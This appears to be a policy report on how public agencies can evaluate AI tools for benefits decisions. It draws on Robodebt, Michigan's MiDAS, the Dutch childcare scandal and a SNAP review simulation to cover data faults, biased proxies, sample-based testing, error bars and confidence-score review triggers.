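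Existing records can give very different values for *q*. In *Eldridge*, the parties disputed how often the agency made mistakes about disability benefits. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent among reconsideration decisions that people appealed, 12.2 per cent among all denials, and 3.3 per cent after leaving out reversals at the quicker reconsideration stage. At a harm of 5,000, unaided work would cost 200 with the lowest figure and 645 with the middle one. Checking with a detection rate of 0.2 would cost 332, so it looks better than unaided work with the middle figure but worse with the lowest. The U.S. Supreme Court was wary of all these rates, because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal and a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless. The rates also leave out mistakes that nobody appealed. A department would learn more by having experts decide a random sample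 of past cases again and comparing their answers with those of both the staff and the tool.

Caution can also harm claimants. In the example with a detection rate of 0.6, staff who check the chatbot's output make 320 wrong decisions in 10,000, while staff working unaided make 500. Refusing the tool would therefore leave 180 more claimants with wrong decisions. Claimants would also wait longer, because each unaided case takes almost three times as much work as a check. The formulas include that work but not the effect of the wait on claimants. The Court observed in *Eldridge* that extra safeguards can also hurt claimants, because money spent protecting people who turn out to be ineligible may reduce what is available to those who deserve help.

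Still, a tool with the same error rate as the staff may be less safe. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule affects only her own claimants, while a chatbot that misstates it can mislead every office on the same day. An error repeated across offices may be easier to find and correct once somebody notices it, but until then it can do harm on a scale that an average error rate doesn't show. This is a good reason to limit early use, though not to ignore the errors that staff already make.

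### Food assistance: review time against payment errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Auditors intensively review a random sample of cases, so each state has an estimate of its existing errors. The payment error rate is the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits issued. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6 per cent or more must pay at least 5 per cent of its benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full.

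*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates three ways of choosing what experienced staff should double-check before benefits go out. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and staff search the riskiest for mistakes in chosen categories such as earned income. In AI-based review, a language model reads the file and flags particular discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. In combined review, staff check the flags first, in order of risk, and then search cases without flags.

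The errors came from audit data for 2024, and the risk model was trained on the previous two years. Chohlas-Wood invented the AI flags, assuming that the AI would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 per cent of its flags would point to real errors. Checking a flag took 5 minutes and corrected a real error 80 per cent of the time. Searching a category took 10 minutes and corrected whatever errors it contained 50 per cent of the time. Staff time cost $40 an hour.

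On these assumptions, a flag costs $3.33 to check and has a 64 per cent chance of leading to a correction, so under the *pdL* rule it is worth checking if the error would do more than about $5 of harm. The audits counted only errors above $56. A tool whose flags are wrong a fifth of the time can therefore be good enough for this job, because a false flag wastes five minutes and does not by itself change anyone's benefits.

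Of the 49 jurisdictions in the simulation, 27 started at or above 6 per cent. Combined review brought 26 of them below that level, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Where both combined and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review cost a median of about seven times as much. AI-based review did worst because it could not find errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. It reached the target quickly in California, but in Massachusetts it ran out of detectable errors before reaching it.

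When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, combined review stayed cheaper in most places, but its advantage shrank. When ordinary searches succeeded 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, risk-based review cost only 2.8 times as much as combined review. He did not separately vary the share of flags that are real, which could matter a great deal. Staff spend about 8 minutes on flags for each error they correct if 80 per cent of flags are real, but would spend about 31 minutes if only 20 per cent were. The costs also exclude building the system and correcting the errors that staff find. Nobody yet knows whether a real tool would perform as assumed, and Chohlas-Wood calls for tests against human assessments, followed by pilots.

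The simulation measures harm by the state's payment error rate, which does not reflect all the harm to households. An overpayment of $60 and an underpayment of $60 count equally, even if the underpaid family goes short of food. The audit data cover only households that receive SNAP, so they omit families wrongly turned away. The rate also excludes the harm to a family that waits an extra week because a false flag prompted a request for more documents. A state could get its error rate below 6 per cent and still leave such families worse off, which is why Chohlas-Wood wants pilots to measure processing times, paperwork and access to the correct benefit as well as payment errors.

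## Checking the data behind the output

In the SNAP simulation, Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80 per cent of the AI's flags would point to real errors. Faulty data could push a real tool's rate far below that. A department can find many of these faults before it runs the tool. Caseworkers and claimants are among the people best placed to find them, because they know what the records should contain.

### Why a small fault matters

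Suppose a department has 100,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are wrong. Its tool flags 90 per cent of the wrong claims and 5 per cent of the sound ones. Because there are 99 sound claims for every wrong one, most of the claims it flags are sound. Now suppose the tool also compares claimants with tax records, and flags another 3 per cent of the sound claims because it matches some claimants to another person's records.

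| | Wrong claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mix-ups | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| With mix-ups | 900 | 7,920 | 10% |

The mix-ups cause the tool to flag 2,970 more sound claims. It still catches 90 per cent of the wrong claims, so a department that tracked only that figure would not notice the increase.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on which claims the tool checks. If 10 per cent of the claims were wrong, 67 per cent of the same tool's flags would be correct. A tool that does well on high-risk cases can therefore do badly when a department extends it to all claims.

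Australia took this risk with Robodebt. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, says the welfare department used to find about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year between the income people declared and what their employers reported to the tax office. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. Under Robodebt, the department set out to pursue all the discrepancies, going back to 2010. A royal commission later observed that the files staff had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the overpayments, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the commission's findings by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia.

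### Wrong, missing and outdated records

Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud while evidence that cleared them was missing from its computer system. From October 2013, the agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reports that some older records did not transfer properly to MiDAS and others were too damaged to recover even from the previous system. By the spring of 2014, claimants were showing judges documents that disproved the allegations. They had already sent these to the agency, which had not considered them.

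The rule was also at fault, because in many cases MiDAS turned a suspicion directly into a finding of fraud and imposed a penalty. A conflict between two records may show that a payment was wrong, but it can't show that the claimant lied. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people faced fines as high as $100,000.

Oversight failed at several points. The design of the agency's system allowed it to run without human oversight, according to the news outlet Bridge Michigan. People could appeal, but Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given them adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time. Judges were dismissing allegations by July 2014, yet the automatic findings continued until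 August 2015.

MiDAS's exact error rate is hard to establish. It flagged 53,633 cases, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93 per cent of the findings the state had re-examined were wrong. That rate may not hold for the rest. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says that staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 cases it had yet to finish reviewing. But it puts the number of people affected at about 40,000, and Open Minds counts at least 20,000 false accusations. Even if every other finding was right, about half of the people accused had not committed fraud.

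According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the agency said in the autumn of 2015 that employees would start to double-check MiDAS's findings. This would help catch a bad inference from a complete file, but it would do much less about a lost document, because the employee would be checking the same incomplete file that the program had used.

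A department can look for faulty records by having caseworkers compare a random sample from the database with the original letters, payslips or forms. This would not have revealed Michigan's problem, because the sample can't include records that are missing from the database. To find missing records, caseworkers also need to take documents that claimants sent in and look for each one in the database. When a department moves to a new system, its technical staff should count the records before and after the transfer and open some of them to check that the contents are intact.

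The size of the sample limits what a check can show. If caseworkers check 300 random records and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Among 100,000 claimants, that would be about 1,000 faulty records. A department might accept this for a tool that drafts reminder letters, but not for one that stops payments.

Some records were once correct but are now out of date. Staff can check when someone last confirmed a claimant's address, job or household, and ask a sample of claimants whether these details are still correct. The oldest records deserve the most attention, although even last month's record can be wrong if the claimant's circumstances have changed since.

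### Matching records across databases

Matching software may join records that belong to different people, or fail to join records that belong to the same person. Robodebt compared names, birth dates and addresses because the law restricted the use of tax file numbers. The department told Glenn that only about 20 identities a year were mismatched, which would be very few among about six million matches. This is the department's own figure, and it presumably covers only the mismatches that somebody noticed.

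Employers' names also caused complaints. A claimant might declare her wages from "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's, while the tax office held the company's formal name. The software could then treat her declared pay as undeclared. According to Self Employed Australia, one Centrelink worker warned in January 2017 that mistakes in identifying employers could make the system count income twice. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer could resolve a mismatch by searching the business register or speaking to the claimant.

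Looser matching rules would remove some of these errors. The department's software already ignored a missing "Pty Ltd" at the end of a company name. But if the rules become too loose, the software will merge two real employers and miss a claimant's undeclared second job. The data team can look for both kinds of error by pulling a few hundred matches and a few hundred failed matches at random for caseworkers to trace by hand. Claimants can help where a business trades under one name and pays wages under another.

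### When correct data measure the wrong thing

Robodebt's best-known fault would have remained even if every match had been right. Australian law sets most benefits by what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office normally held only a total for the year. The department estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging that total evenly over the period of employment.

Suppose Mina works on and off for one employer, earning 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, for a total of 26,000 dollars in the year. Her employer reports a single period of employment lasting the whole year. She claims a benefit only in the fortnights without work, and truthfully declares no income in them. Averaging assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight.

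Suppose the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 200. With an income of 1,000 she would be entitled to only 200, so the system calculates that she was overpaid 400 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her 5,200 dollars, though she owes nothing.

Dan has the same job and pay, but he claims the benefit in the 13 fortnights when he is working and declares nothing.

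| | Mina | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Real income in each fortnight on benefit | 0 | 2,000 |
| Income after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real debt | 0 | 7,800 |
| Debt after averaging | 5,200 | 5,200 |

Averaging produces the same bill for both of them because the yearly total doesn't show when they earned the money. Mina gets a bill for money she does not owe, and Dan's bill is too low. Glenn likewise found that averaging overstated some people's debts and worked in other people's favour. When he asked how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, the department said it had not modelled this.

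More precise employment dates would have protected Mina because the system would have spread her pay over only the fortnights she worked. Glenn describes a student who works two weeks each holiday and whose employer may report this as one unbroken job. But precise dates would not help someone whose hours change from week to week within the same job. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that students are particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

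The department had used averaging for decades, but its guidelines allowed it only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. According to the same guidelines, the result might be wrong for people who worked part of the year or whose income varied. Under Robodebt, averaging became the automatic response when somebody did not reply or accounted for only some of their income. The department also stopped asking employers for payroll records, and left people to find payslips that could be five years old. Many of them no longer claimed benefits, and some of the letters went to their last known address, so a person could be given a debt because that address was out of date.

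The department had an early chance to catch this. In 2015 it ran a pilot with about 2,600 people, and reported afterwards that appeals were below the normal rate. But only 40 per cent of the people in the pilot had contacted the department after its first letter, so the low number of appeals was weak evidence that the debts were right. The royal commission concluded from the same pilot that, at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, because they rested on averages.

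Outside scrutiny did not stop the scheme either. Glenn criticised the letters, the lack of help for claimants and the speed of the rollout, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. That judgement left open whether a yearly total was adequate information. He also noted that about 20 per cent of cases ended without a debt after contact with the claimant, much as under the old manual process. The similar rate did not show that the debts were equally accurate, because the new system also raised debts against people who never replied.

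Glenn's reassurance also deserves less weight because the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* records a finding that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation. The department continued the scheme until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

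Staff could have exposed the problem with averaging at little cost by taking a few hundred people whose payslips were already on file, calculating each debt from the payslips and again from the yearly total, and comparing the two. Caseworkers can run the same check on any measure that stands in for another, if lawyers or policy staff first say what the decision is legally about. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions and data sources behind such measures, and make the rules of automated systems available for independent experts to examine.

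### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes how the Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to make predictions about childcare benefits. The officials' decisions then discriminated against minority groups.

Even an accurate record of nationality is no evidence that a particular parent has claimed wrongly. Nationality was a poor proxy for the parent's conduct, but the rule built into the algorithm gave it weight anyway. The algorithm only advised the officials who made the decisions, but their involvement did not prevent the discrimination, so human oversight failed to do what people usually recommend it for.

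Analysts can look for this fault by listing every feature a model uses and asking what each has to do with the decision. Deleting a suspect feature may not be enough, because a postcode or a language preference can carry much of the same information. Analysts should also take a random sample of claims and compare how often the tool flags each group with how often a full review finds something wrong. An outside equality body could run the comparison if the department gave it access, and it would have less reason than the department to accept a convenient explanation.

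### Past decisions as the standard of truth

The claims for that comparison need to be chosen at random because a department's past investigations can make a group look riskier than it is. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 claimants, and in each group 200 claims are wrong. Investigators examine half of the first group's claims and a tenth of the second's. If they catch every wrong claim among those they examine, the files will show about 100 wrong claims in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on those files will learn that the first group is five times as risky as the second. The department may then investigate the first group even more, and the findings will seem to confirm the model.

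Ordinary decisions have a similar problem. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44 per cent of SNAP denials in the United States are incorrect, and that the federal workers' compensation system gets between 20 and 40 per cent of its decisions wrong. If a model reproduced those SNAP denials exactly, 44 in every 100 would be wrong, but the department would score it 100 per cent accurate when comparing it with the old files. Past decisions may also depend on which official handled the case, and a model trained on them would then learn a blend of the officials' habits.

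The expert review of past cases that measures how often staff make mistakes will also reveal this, as long as the experts don't see the original outcome. If two experts review each case separately, the department also learns how often they disagree, which matters later when it needs reference answers for testing. Quality assurance staff are well suited to this work. American unemployment programmes, for example, could build on their existing teams, which review a random selection of decisions every quarter.

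A department can use old cases without treating their outcomes as correct. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues built a language model tool that suggests questions for officials to ask when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended. The tool learned from past claims, but the official still decided whether the person was eligible. A badly chosen question can still lead to a wrong decision, but the official has a better chance of noticing the problem than if the tool had given a verdict.

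### People missing from the data

A department's old files cover only people who dealt with it. They leave out families who gave up on the form, and usually contain little about people who have just arrived in the country or seldom use official services. Revenue NSW left out people it knew too little about, which sensibly avoided training the model on sparse records, but accuracy measured on the remaining people does not show how well the model works for the people left out.

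The period the data covers can create the same gap. Magesh and colleagues used claims from January 2022 onwards because those from the height of the pandemic were unusual. Their records still covered more than 3.3 million questions about why people had left their jobs. But a model trained on data that doesn't include a sudden wave of redundancies may do worse in the next one, when officials have the least time to check it.

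Analysts can compare the people in the data with a census or with the department's full list of claimants, by age, language, disability and kind of work. Welfare advisers and advocacy groups may notice missing groups that no official list would show. The department has to collect extra cases from the smaller groups, because an ordinary sample will include too few. If a group makes up 2 per cent of claimants, a random sample of 500 will include about 10 of its members. If the tool is wrong for one in ten people in that group, it still has a 35 per cent chance of getting all 10 right.

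### Outdated and conflicting guidance

A chatbot for caseworkers usually works by retrieval. Software searches a store of documents for passages that seem to fit the question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. If the store contains both an old rule and a new one, the model may use either.

Robodebt's deadlines show how easily this could happen. At first, people had 21 days from the date of the letter to respond. In 2017 the department changed this to 28 days from the day they received the letter. If a chatbot's store had held both versions, it might have given a caseworker the old deadline with a link to a real official page. Opening the link would have made her more confident in the wrong answer, unless the page also showed when that deadline had stopped applying.

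Some old guidance should be kept, because an official who reviews a decision from 2016 may need the rule that applied then. It is safer to give each document an owner, a start date and an end date, and to set up the search to select guidance by the date of the case. The policy staff who write the guidance can then test the chatbot by listing rules that changed recently and asking about one case from before each change and one from after. They should repeat this test after every major amendment.

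Conflicts between current documents are harder to resolve. The Australian guideline reserved averaging for the last resort, but the system applied it automatically. A chatbot might have quoted the guideline correctly while the department was doing something else. Somebody with authority has to decide which rule is right, because better search cannot settle such a conflict. Until then, the chatbot should show both rules or send the question to a person.

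### Recent evidence on government data

A December 2023 audit of how Michigan's unemployment agency caught fraud during the pandemic found that the agency had undercalculated penalties and paid people who were dead, according to WCMU's *House lawmakers hear from state unemployment agency over 5th pandemic-related audit* (2024). Ten years earlier, the agency's system had been accusing innocent people. An agency can evidently be too suspicious in one period and too trusting in another, and officials cannot tell which from the number of fraud findings alone. Matching claims with death records could prevent payments to the dead, but a careless match would cut off living people who share a name and birth date with someone who has died.

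Bridge Michigan reports that the agency awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The replacement will require another transfer of records, and the agency lost evidence during an earlier transfer.

In Australia, the royal commission found that a 2004 protocol did not accurately describe what the welfare department was doing with tax data, and that the tax office had taken no specific steps to make sure every use was lawful. In 2023 the commission recommended, among other things, a review of whether the two departments had properly documented every step of their data-matching programmes. Often only the agency that collected the data can say why it collected them, what it leaves out and how often it corrects them, so a department that wants to reuse the data should ask that agency first.

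None of these findings gives a general error rate for government records. The American estimates count wrong decisions, which can result from misread rules as well as bad records, and an audit of one agency is a poor guide to another. A department has little choice but to sample its own records to estimate their error rate.

### Telling staff about poor data

There is little direct evidence that officials rely less on a tool once they know its data are weak. The practitioners Vereschak and colleagues interviewed valued openness about how a team prepares its data, but interviews cannot show whether such information changes what people do with an output. Experiments that vary what people learn about the data could show this, but few have involved officials.

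Alon-Barkat and Busuioc come closest to testing how officials respond to information about data quality, though that was not their question. In an experiment with 904 members of the Dutch public, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the person concerned. When they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, they did not find this pattern. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. That may be right, but civil servants might have behaved differently from the public anyway, and there was no comparable group from before the scandal. The researchers also did not tell some participants that the data were good and others that they were bad. Months of news about families ruined by the scandal are also a much stronger warning than a short note about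 data quality.

What the department discloses to staff probably matters a good deal. In the example of 100,000 claims, it could tell them that only one flag in ten is right. That doesn't help them tell which one, and they may start ignoring flags, including the 900 that are right, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. Suppose instead that the 2,970 flags caused by mix-ups, and no others, carry a note that the software matched the claimant on name alone. Staff can then confirm those claimants' identities first. Among the remaining flags, the share that are right returns to 15 per cent. Notes in a real system would not match the errors so exactly, but they would still direct staff to particular cases.

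A department could test this by giving all staff the same past cases, showing the notes to a randomly chosen half of the staff, and comparing how many wrong flags each group rejects and how many right ones it keeps. Glenn recommended a similar note warning claimants that debts from averaged income might be less accurate. That could help only people who received and understood the letter, and averaging most affected those who had not replied.

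Staff also need permission to act on what they know. The Centrelink worker who spoke out in 2017 said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The responsible minister's office publicly said the claims were incorrect, but the department introduced a manual check. The royal commission took the check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

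## Testing outputs before staff rely on them

Even when the records and guidance are sound, a tool can misread them. A department can measure how often this happens by running the tool on cases with known answers before any official acts on an output. The procedure below tests only the tool, so the department also needs a separate test of how staff use its right and wrong answers.

1. Draw a sample of the department's own cases.
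2. Have experts write a reference answer for each case without seeing the tool's output.
3. Fix the pass mark.
4. Run the tool as staff will use it, and score the outputs.
5. Run it several more times without changing anything.
6. Change the set-up, for example the wording of the instructions, and see which answers change.
7. Sort the errors by type and by the groups of people they affect.

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) gives similar advice in a testing framework for the UK public sector. Teams should set targets at the start of a project, test the model on cases held back from training, compare errors between groups, and retest after every change. A final report recommends going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or reworking the tool. CDDO's post introducing the framework, *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), describes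 it as a shared baseline that departments can adapt.

### Why the department needs its own cases

Suppliers often point to benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with known answers. The Open Data Institute has released one called CitizenQuery-UK, which tests how accurately language models answer questions about government information. A department could use it to rule out a weak model. But a high score would be poor evidence that a chatbot using the department's own guidance and instructions applies the housing rules correctly to a claimant whose partner has just moved in. The institute also calls for rigorous testing before use.

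Ready-made test data for such a task seldom exist. After a pilot in Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) concluded that nobody has the right dataset to hand, and that creating realistic and unusual cases takes work by both people and AI. Old case files are a good starting point if experts decide the cases again. Developers should not test the tool on the cases they used to improve its instructions, because the score would mostly show that they had fixed mistakes they already knew about.

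A random sample will contain few unusual cases, so the department needs to add some. The Australian Government's *Statement 28*, part of its guidance on AI, requires agencies to simulate such cases. But the extra cases distort the overall score. Suppose 90 per cent of claims are simple, and the tool gets 95 per cent of simple claims right but only 60 per cent of complicated ones. If half the test cases are complicated, the tool will score 77.5 per cent overall, although it would get 91.5 per cent right on the normal mix of claims. The department should report the score for the normal mix together with the 60 per cent for complicated claims. The lower figure may be a reason not to use the tool for complicated claims.

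Software can compare a label with a reference answer, but a summary or a written reply needs a reviewer. Participants in the Singapore pilot mostly used people or a second language model. The model is cheaper than human reviewers, but many participants said its risks needed controls. One sensible control is to have people score a random sample of the same outputs and check how often the model's scores match theirs.

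### Setting the pass mark

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the UK framework's illustrative threshold is for reviewers to judge more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. In the earlier cost example, a tool at that threshold would be good enough to use unchecked only if a wrong decision did no more than 100 of harm. The threshold is therefore far too low for a tool that staff rely on when stopping payments.

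Reviewers need to know what "acceptable" means before they start. Otherwise, one reviewer may pass an accurate summary that leaves out a claimant's disability while another fails it, and the score will depend on who read which summaries.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose reviewers accept 43 of 50 outputs, or 86 per cent. The tool seems to have cleared the 80 per cent threshold, but a different 50 cases could have given a different score. The Wilson method, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of AI reasoning, uses for its error bars, gives a range for the true rate. If *r* is the share of acceptable outputs and *n* the number tested, the ends of the range are

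(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[(*r*(1 − *r*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

| Acceptable outputs | Score | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| 430 of 500 | 86% | 83% to 89% |

With 50 outputs, the true rate could be below the threshold, whereas the whole range is above it with 500. Weak tools are also more likely to pass when the sample is small. A tool with a true rate of 75 per cent would score above 80 per cent in about one in six samples of 50, but in fewer than one in 100 samples of 500.

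A perfect score leaves some doubt too. A department that finds no errors in 300 outputs can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, as with the sample of 300 faultless records. A tool with a 1 per cent error rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all 300 right. The simplest textbook error bar would not show this doubt, because its width is zero when every output is right. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

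Proving that a tool has a very low error rate takes many test cases. In the cost example, staff could skip the check on decisions that do 5,000 of harm only if the tool was right at least 99.6 per cent of the time. To show this, the tool would have to get about 750 outputs in a row right. Even a tool with half the permitted error rate would fail this test 78 per cent of the time. A test that allows six errors in 3,000 outputs gives similar confidence, and the better tool would pass it about 61 per cent of the time. Few departments can have experts answer 3,000 cases, so they will usually have to keep the checks for decisions this harmful.

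All these figures assume that each output is a separate piece of evidence. A department learns less from ten answers about each of 50 claims than from one answer about each of 500, because one misread fact can make all ten wrong. If the 500 answers about 50 claims were worth only 180 independent ones, the range for a score of 86 per cent would widen to 80 to 90 per cent.

Differences between tools' test scores need the same caution. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, reports that even with a few thousand test items, a gap of 2 percentage points between two models is often within sampling noise. Suppliers may not mention this uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found error bars noticeably absent from traditional question-and-answer tests. Error bars also cover only the chance variation from sampling test items, so they would not show that the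 reference answers were wrong or that next year's cases will be harder.

### One model, eight set-ups

Yorke's experiment shows how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. Human coders had already sorted questions that MPs put to the UK Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Yorke took 1,200 of these questions, including up to 60 from each topic so that rare topics had enough cases. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled them under eight set-ups, any of which a sensible team might have chosen. The standard set-up gave the model a description of every topic, a rule for choosing between topics, and six worked examples. In other set-ups, Yorke left out the examples, asked for reasoning before the label, added the historical period or the MP's party, or let the model reply in free text.

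Accuracy, meaning agreement with the human coders, ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A team that checked only accuracy would miss that different set-ups gave different labels to 291 (24.3 per cent) of the 1,199 questions with complete results.

| Result across the eight set-ups | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All match the human label | 717 | 59.8% |
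| Some match the human label | 215 | 17.9% |
| All give the same label, but not the human one | 191 | 15.9% |
| Labels differ, and none matches the human one | 76 | 6.3% |

If these had been benefit claims, 215 of them would have come out right or wrong depending on how somebody had written the instructions.

Yorke also ran the standard set-up five times without changing it. The labels for 65 questions (5.4 per cent) changed at least once, even though the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero. A caseworker who asks the same question twice may therefore get different answers, and a department should know how often that happens.

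The 5.4 and 24.3 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because eight sets of labels have more chances to differ than five. Comparing two sets at a time is fairer. Two identical runs disagreed on 2.8 per cent of labels on average, while each alternative set-up disagreed with the standard one on between 5.0 and 11.6 per cent. But the repeats took place about five months after the main experiment, and Yorke had requested the model by a general name rather than a dated version, so the model may have been more or less stable at the earlier date. A department can avoid this problem by keeping to a dated version where the supplier offers one, and testing again before it moves to another.

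All eight set-ups differed from the human coders on 191 questions, which is a warning against treating consistent answers as correct. Some teams run a model several times and take the most common answer. That can remove random variation, but it would not have changed any of these labels, because the set-ups all used the same model and could share the same misunderstanding. The human coders may have been wrong in some of these cases.

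Yorke then kept only the 908 questions on which all eight set-ups agreed. The standard set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent without any change to the labels, because it had been right on only about 40 per cent of the questions left out. Half of the questions about public lands were also removed, so the higher figure describes an easier and different mix of cases. A department may quote such a figure if staff will handle every disputed case themselves once the tool is live. Otherwise the figure is misleading. In either case, the test report should state how many cases the team left out and what kind they were.

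The experiment is also limited to one task and one model. Yorke lost the raw outputs of the original 17 set-ups when a cloud provider's storage environment was deleted, leaving usable labels for only eight. GPT-4o is also old, so its accuracy of about 70 per cent does not show what current models can do. A newer model might give more consistent labels too, but a department would have to repeat the test to find out.

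### Why the choice of set-up can change a conclusion

Officials often use labels to describe a whole set of documents, for example to find out what people complain about most. In Yorke's experiment, the five most common topics were the same under every set-up, but International Affairs overtook Government Operations for first place under three of them. This never happened in the five identical runs. A minister would have got much the same answer about MPs' general concerns from every set-up, but not about their chief concern.

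*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a larger scale. The researchers used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31 per cent of the conclusions were wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion varied from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for classifying ideology and the framing of an issue, at least with some models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a wrong statistical conclusion is not the same as a wrong decision about a claimant.

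A greater worry for a department is how easily someone could get the result they wanted. A researcher who chose among the models and a few rewordings of the instructions could find an effect for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where none existed. A project team under pressure to launch could unintentionally do something similar by rewriting the instructions until the tool passes. To prevent this, the team should first settle on one set-up, then test it on cases it has not used before, and report every set-up it tried.

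Careful wording of instructions won't solve the problem alone. In Baumann and colleagues' analysis, the choice of instructions accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21 per cent for the task itself. For some questions, a department may not need the model. Using 100 human labels without any model labels kept false positives to around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for methods that combined human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. But small human samples miss real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 per cent.

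### Confidence scores as a trigger for review

If staff can't check every output, a department may want to send them only those with low probability scores. A language model calculates a probability for each word or symbol it might write next. Yorke flagged an output for review if the highest probability GPT-4o gave to any valid topic code, at a chosen point in its reply, was below 0.99. Nobody reviewed the outputs, so the results show only which ones reviewers would have received.

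Under the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0 per cent of outputs for review. The unflagged outputs were right 83.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for all outputs, so the score helped to separate right labels from wrong ones. But the rule did not flag about 126 of the roughly 365 wrong labels, so reviewers would never have seen them. Even if reviewers had caught every flagged error, the detection rate could not have exceeded about 0.65.

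When the model was instructed to reason step by step, the same rule flagged only 0.9 per cent of outputs, or about 11. Roughly 378 labels were wrong, so the rule could have caught at most 3 per cent of the errors. Across all eight set-ups, the share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent. A department that reworded its instructions without retesting the cut-off could find that its reviewers had almost nothing to check, and might wrongly conclude that the model was making fewer errors.

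This does not prove that reasoning makes a model overconfident, because when a reply begins with reasoning, Yorke's software may have read the probability before the final label. The score would then not measure confidence in that label. A better method might remove much of the difference between set-ups. Still, a department's own developers could make the same mistake and would discover it only by comparing the scores with reference answers.

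Analysts can use the test sample to choose a cut-off. They count how many outputs each of several cut-offs would flag and how many errors it would miss, choose the one that fits the staff time available, and confirm the choice on fresh cases. They can test other triggers in the same way. For example, a department could send staff every case on which the set-ups disagree. In Yorke's data, this would have flagged 24.3 per cent of outputs, fewer than the score did, but it would have limited the detection rate to just under a half, because in 191 cases every set-up agreed on a label that differed from the human one.

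### Errors by type and group

A single accuracy figure can also hide a category that the tool nearly always gets wrong. Yorke's sample contained 60 questions about public lands. The eight set-ups each labelled them, and 440 of the 480 labels differed from the human coders'. Most of those 440 were International Affairs or Government Operations. When the team sees a pattern like this, they can read the questions to find out whether the model misunderstood the category, the description was poor, or the human coders had followed an odd rule.

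*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) describes a study of social policy debates in which GPT-4 Turbo had high overall accuracy but did much better on some types of argument than on others. Both the share of its labels that were right and the share of real examples it found varied by type.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for rare events, as the Revenue NSW example showed. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* tells police forces not to use overall accuracy for tools that estimate the probability of rare events, especially where missing one has serious consequences. Missed cases and false alarms need separate figures because they do different harm. The guidance gives the example of a false alarm that sends anti-burglary leaflets to one extra postcode, which a force can easily tolerate.

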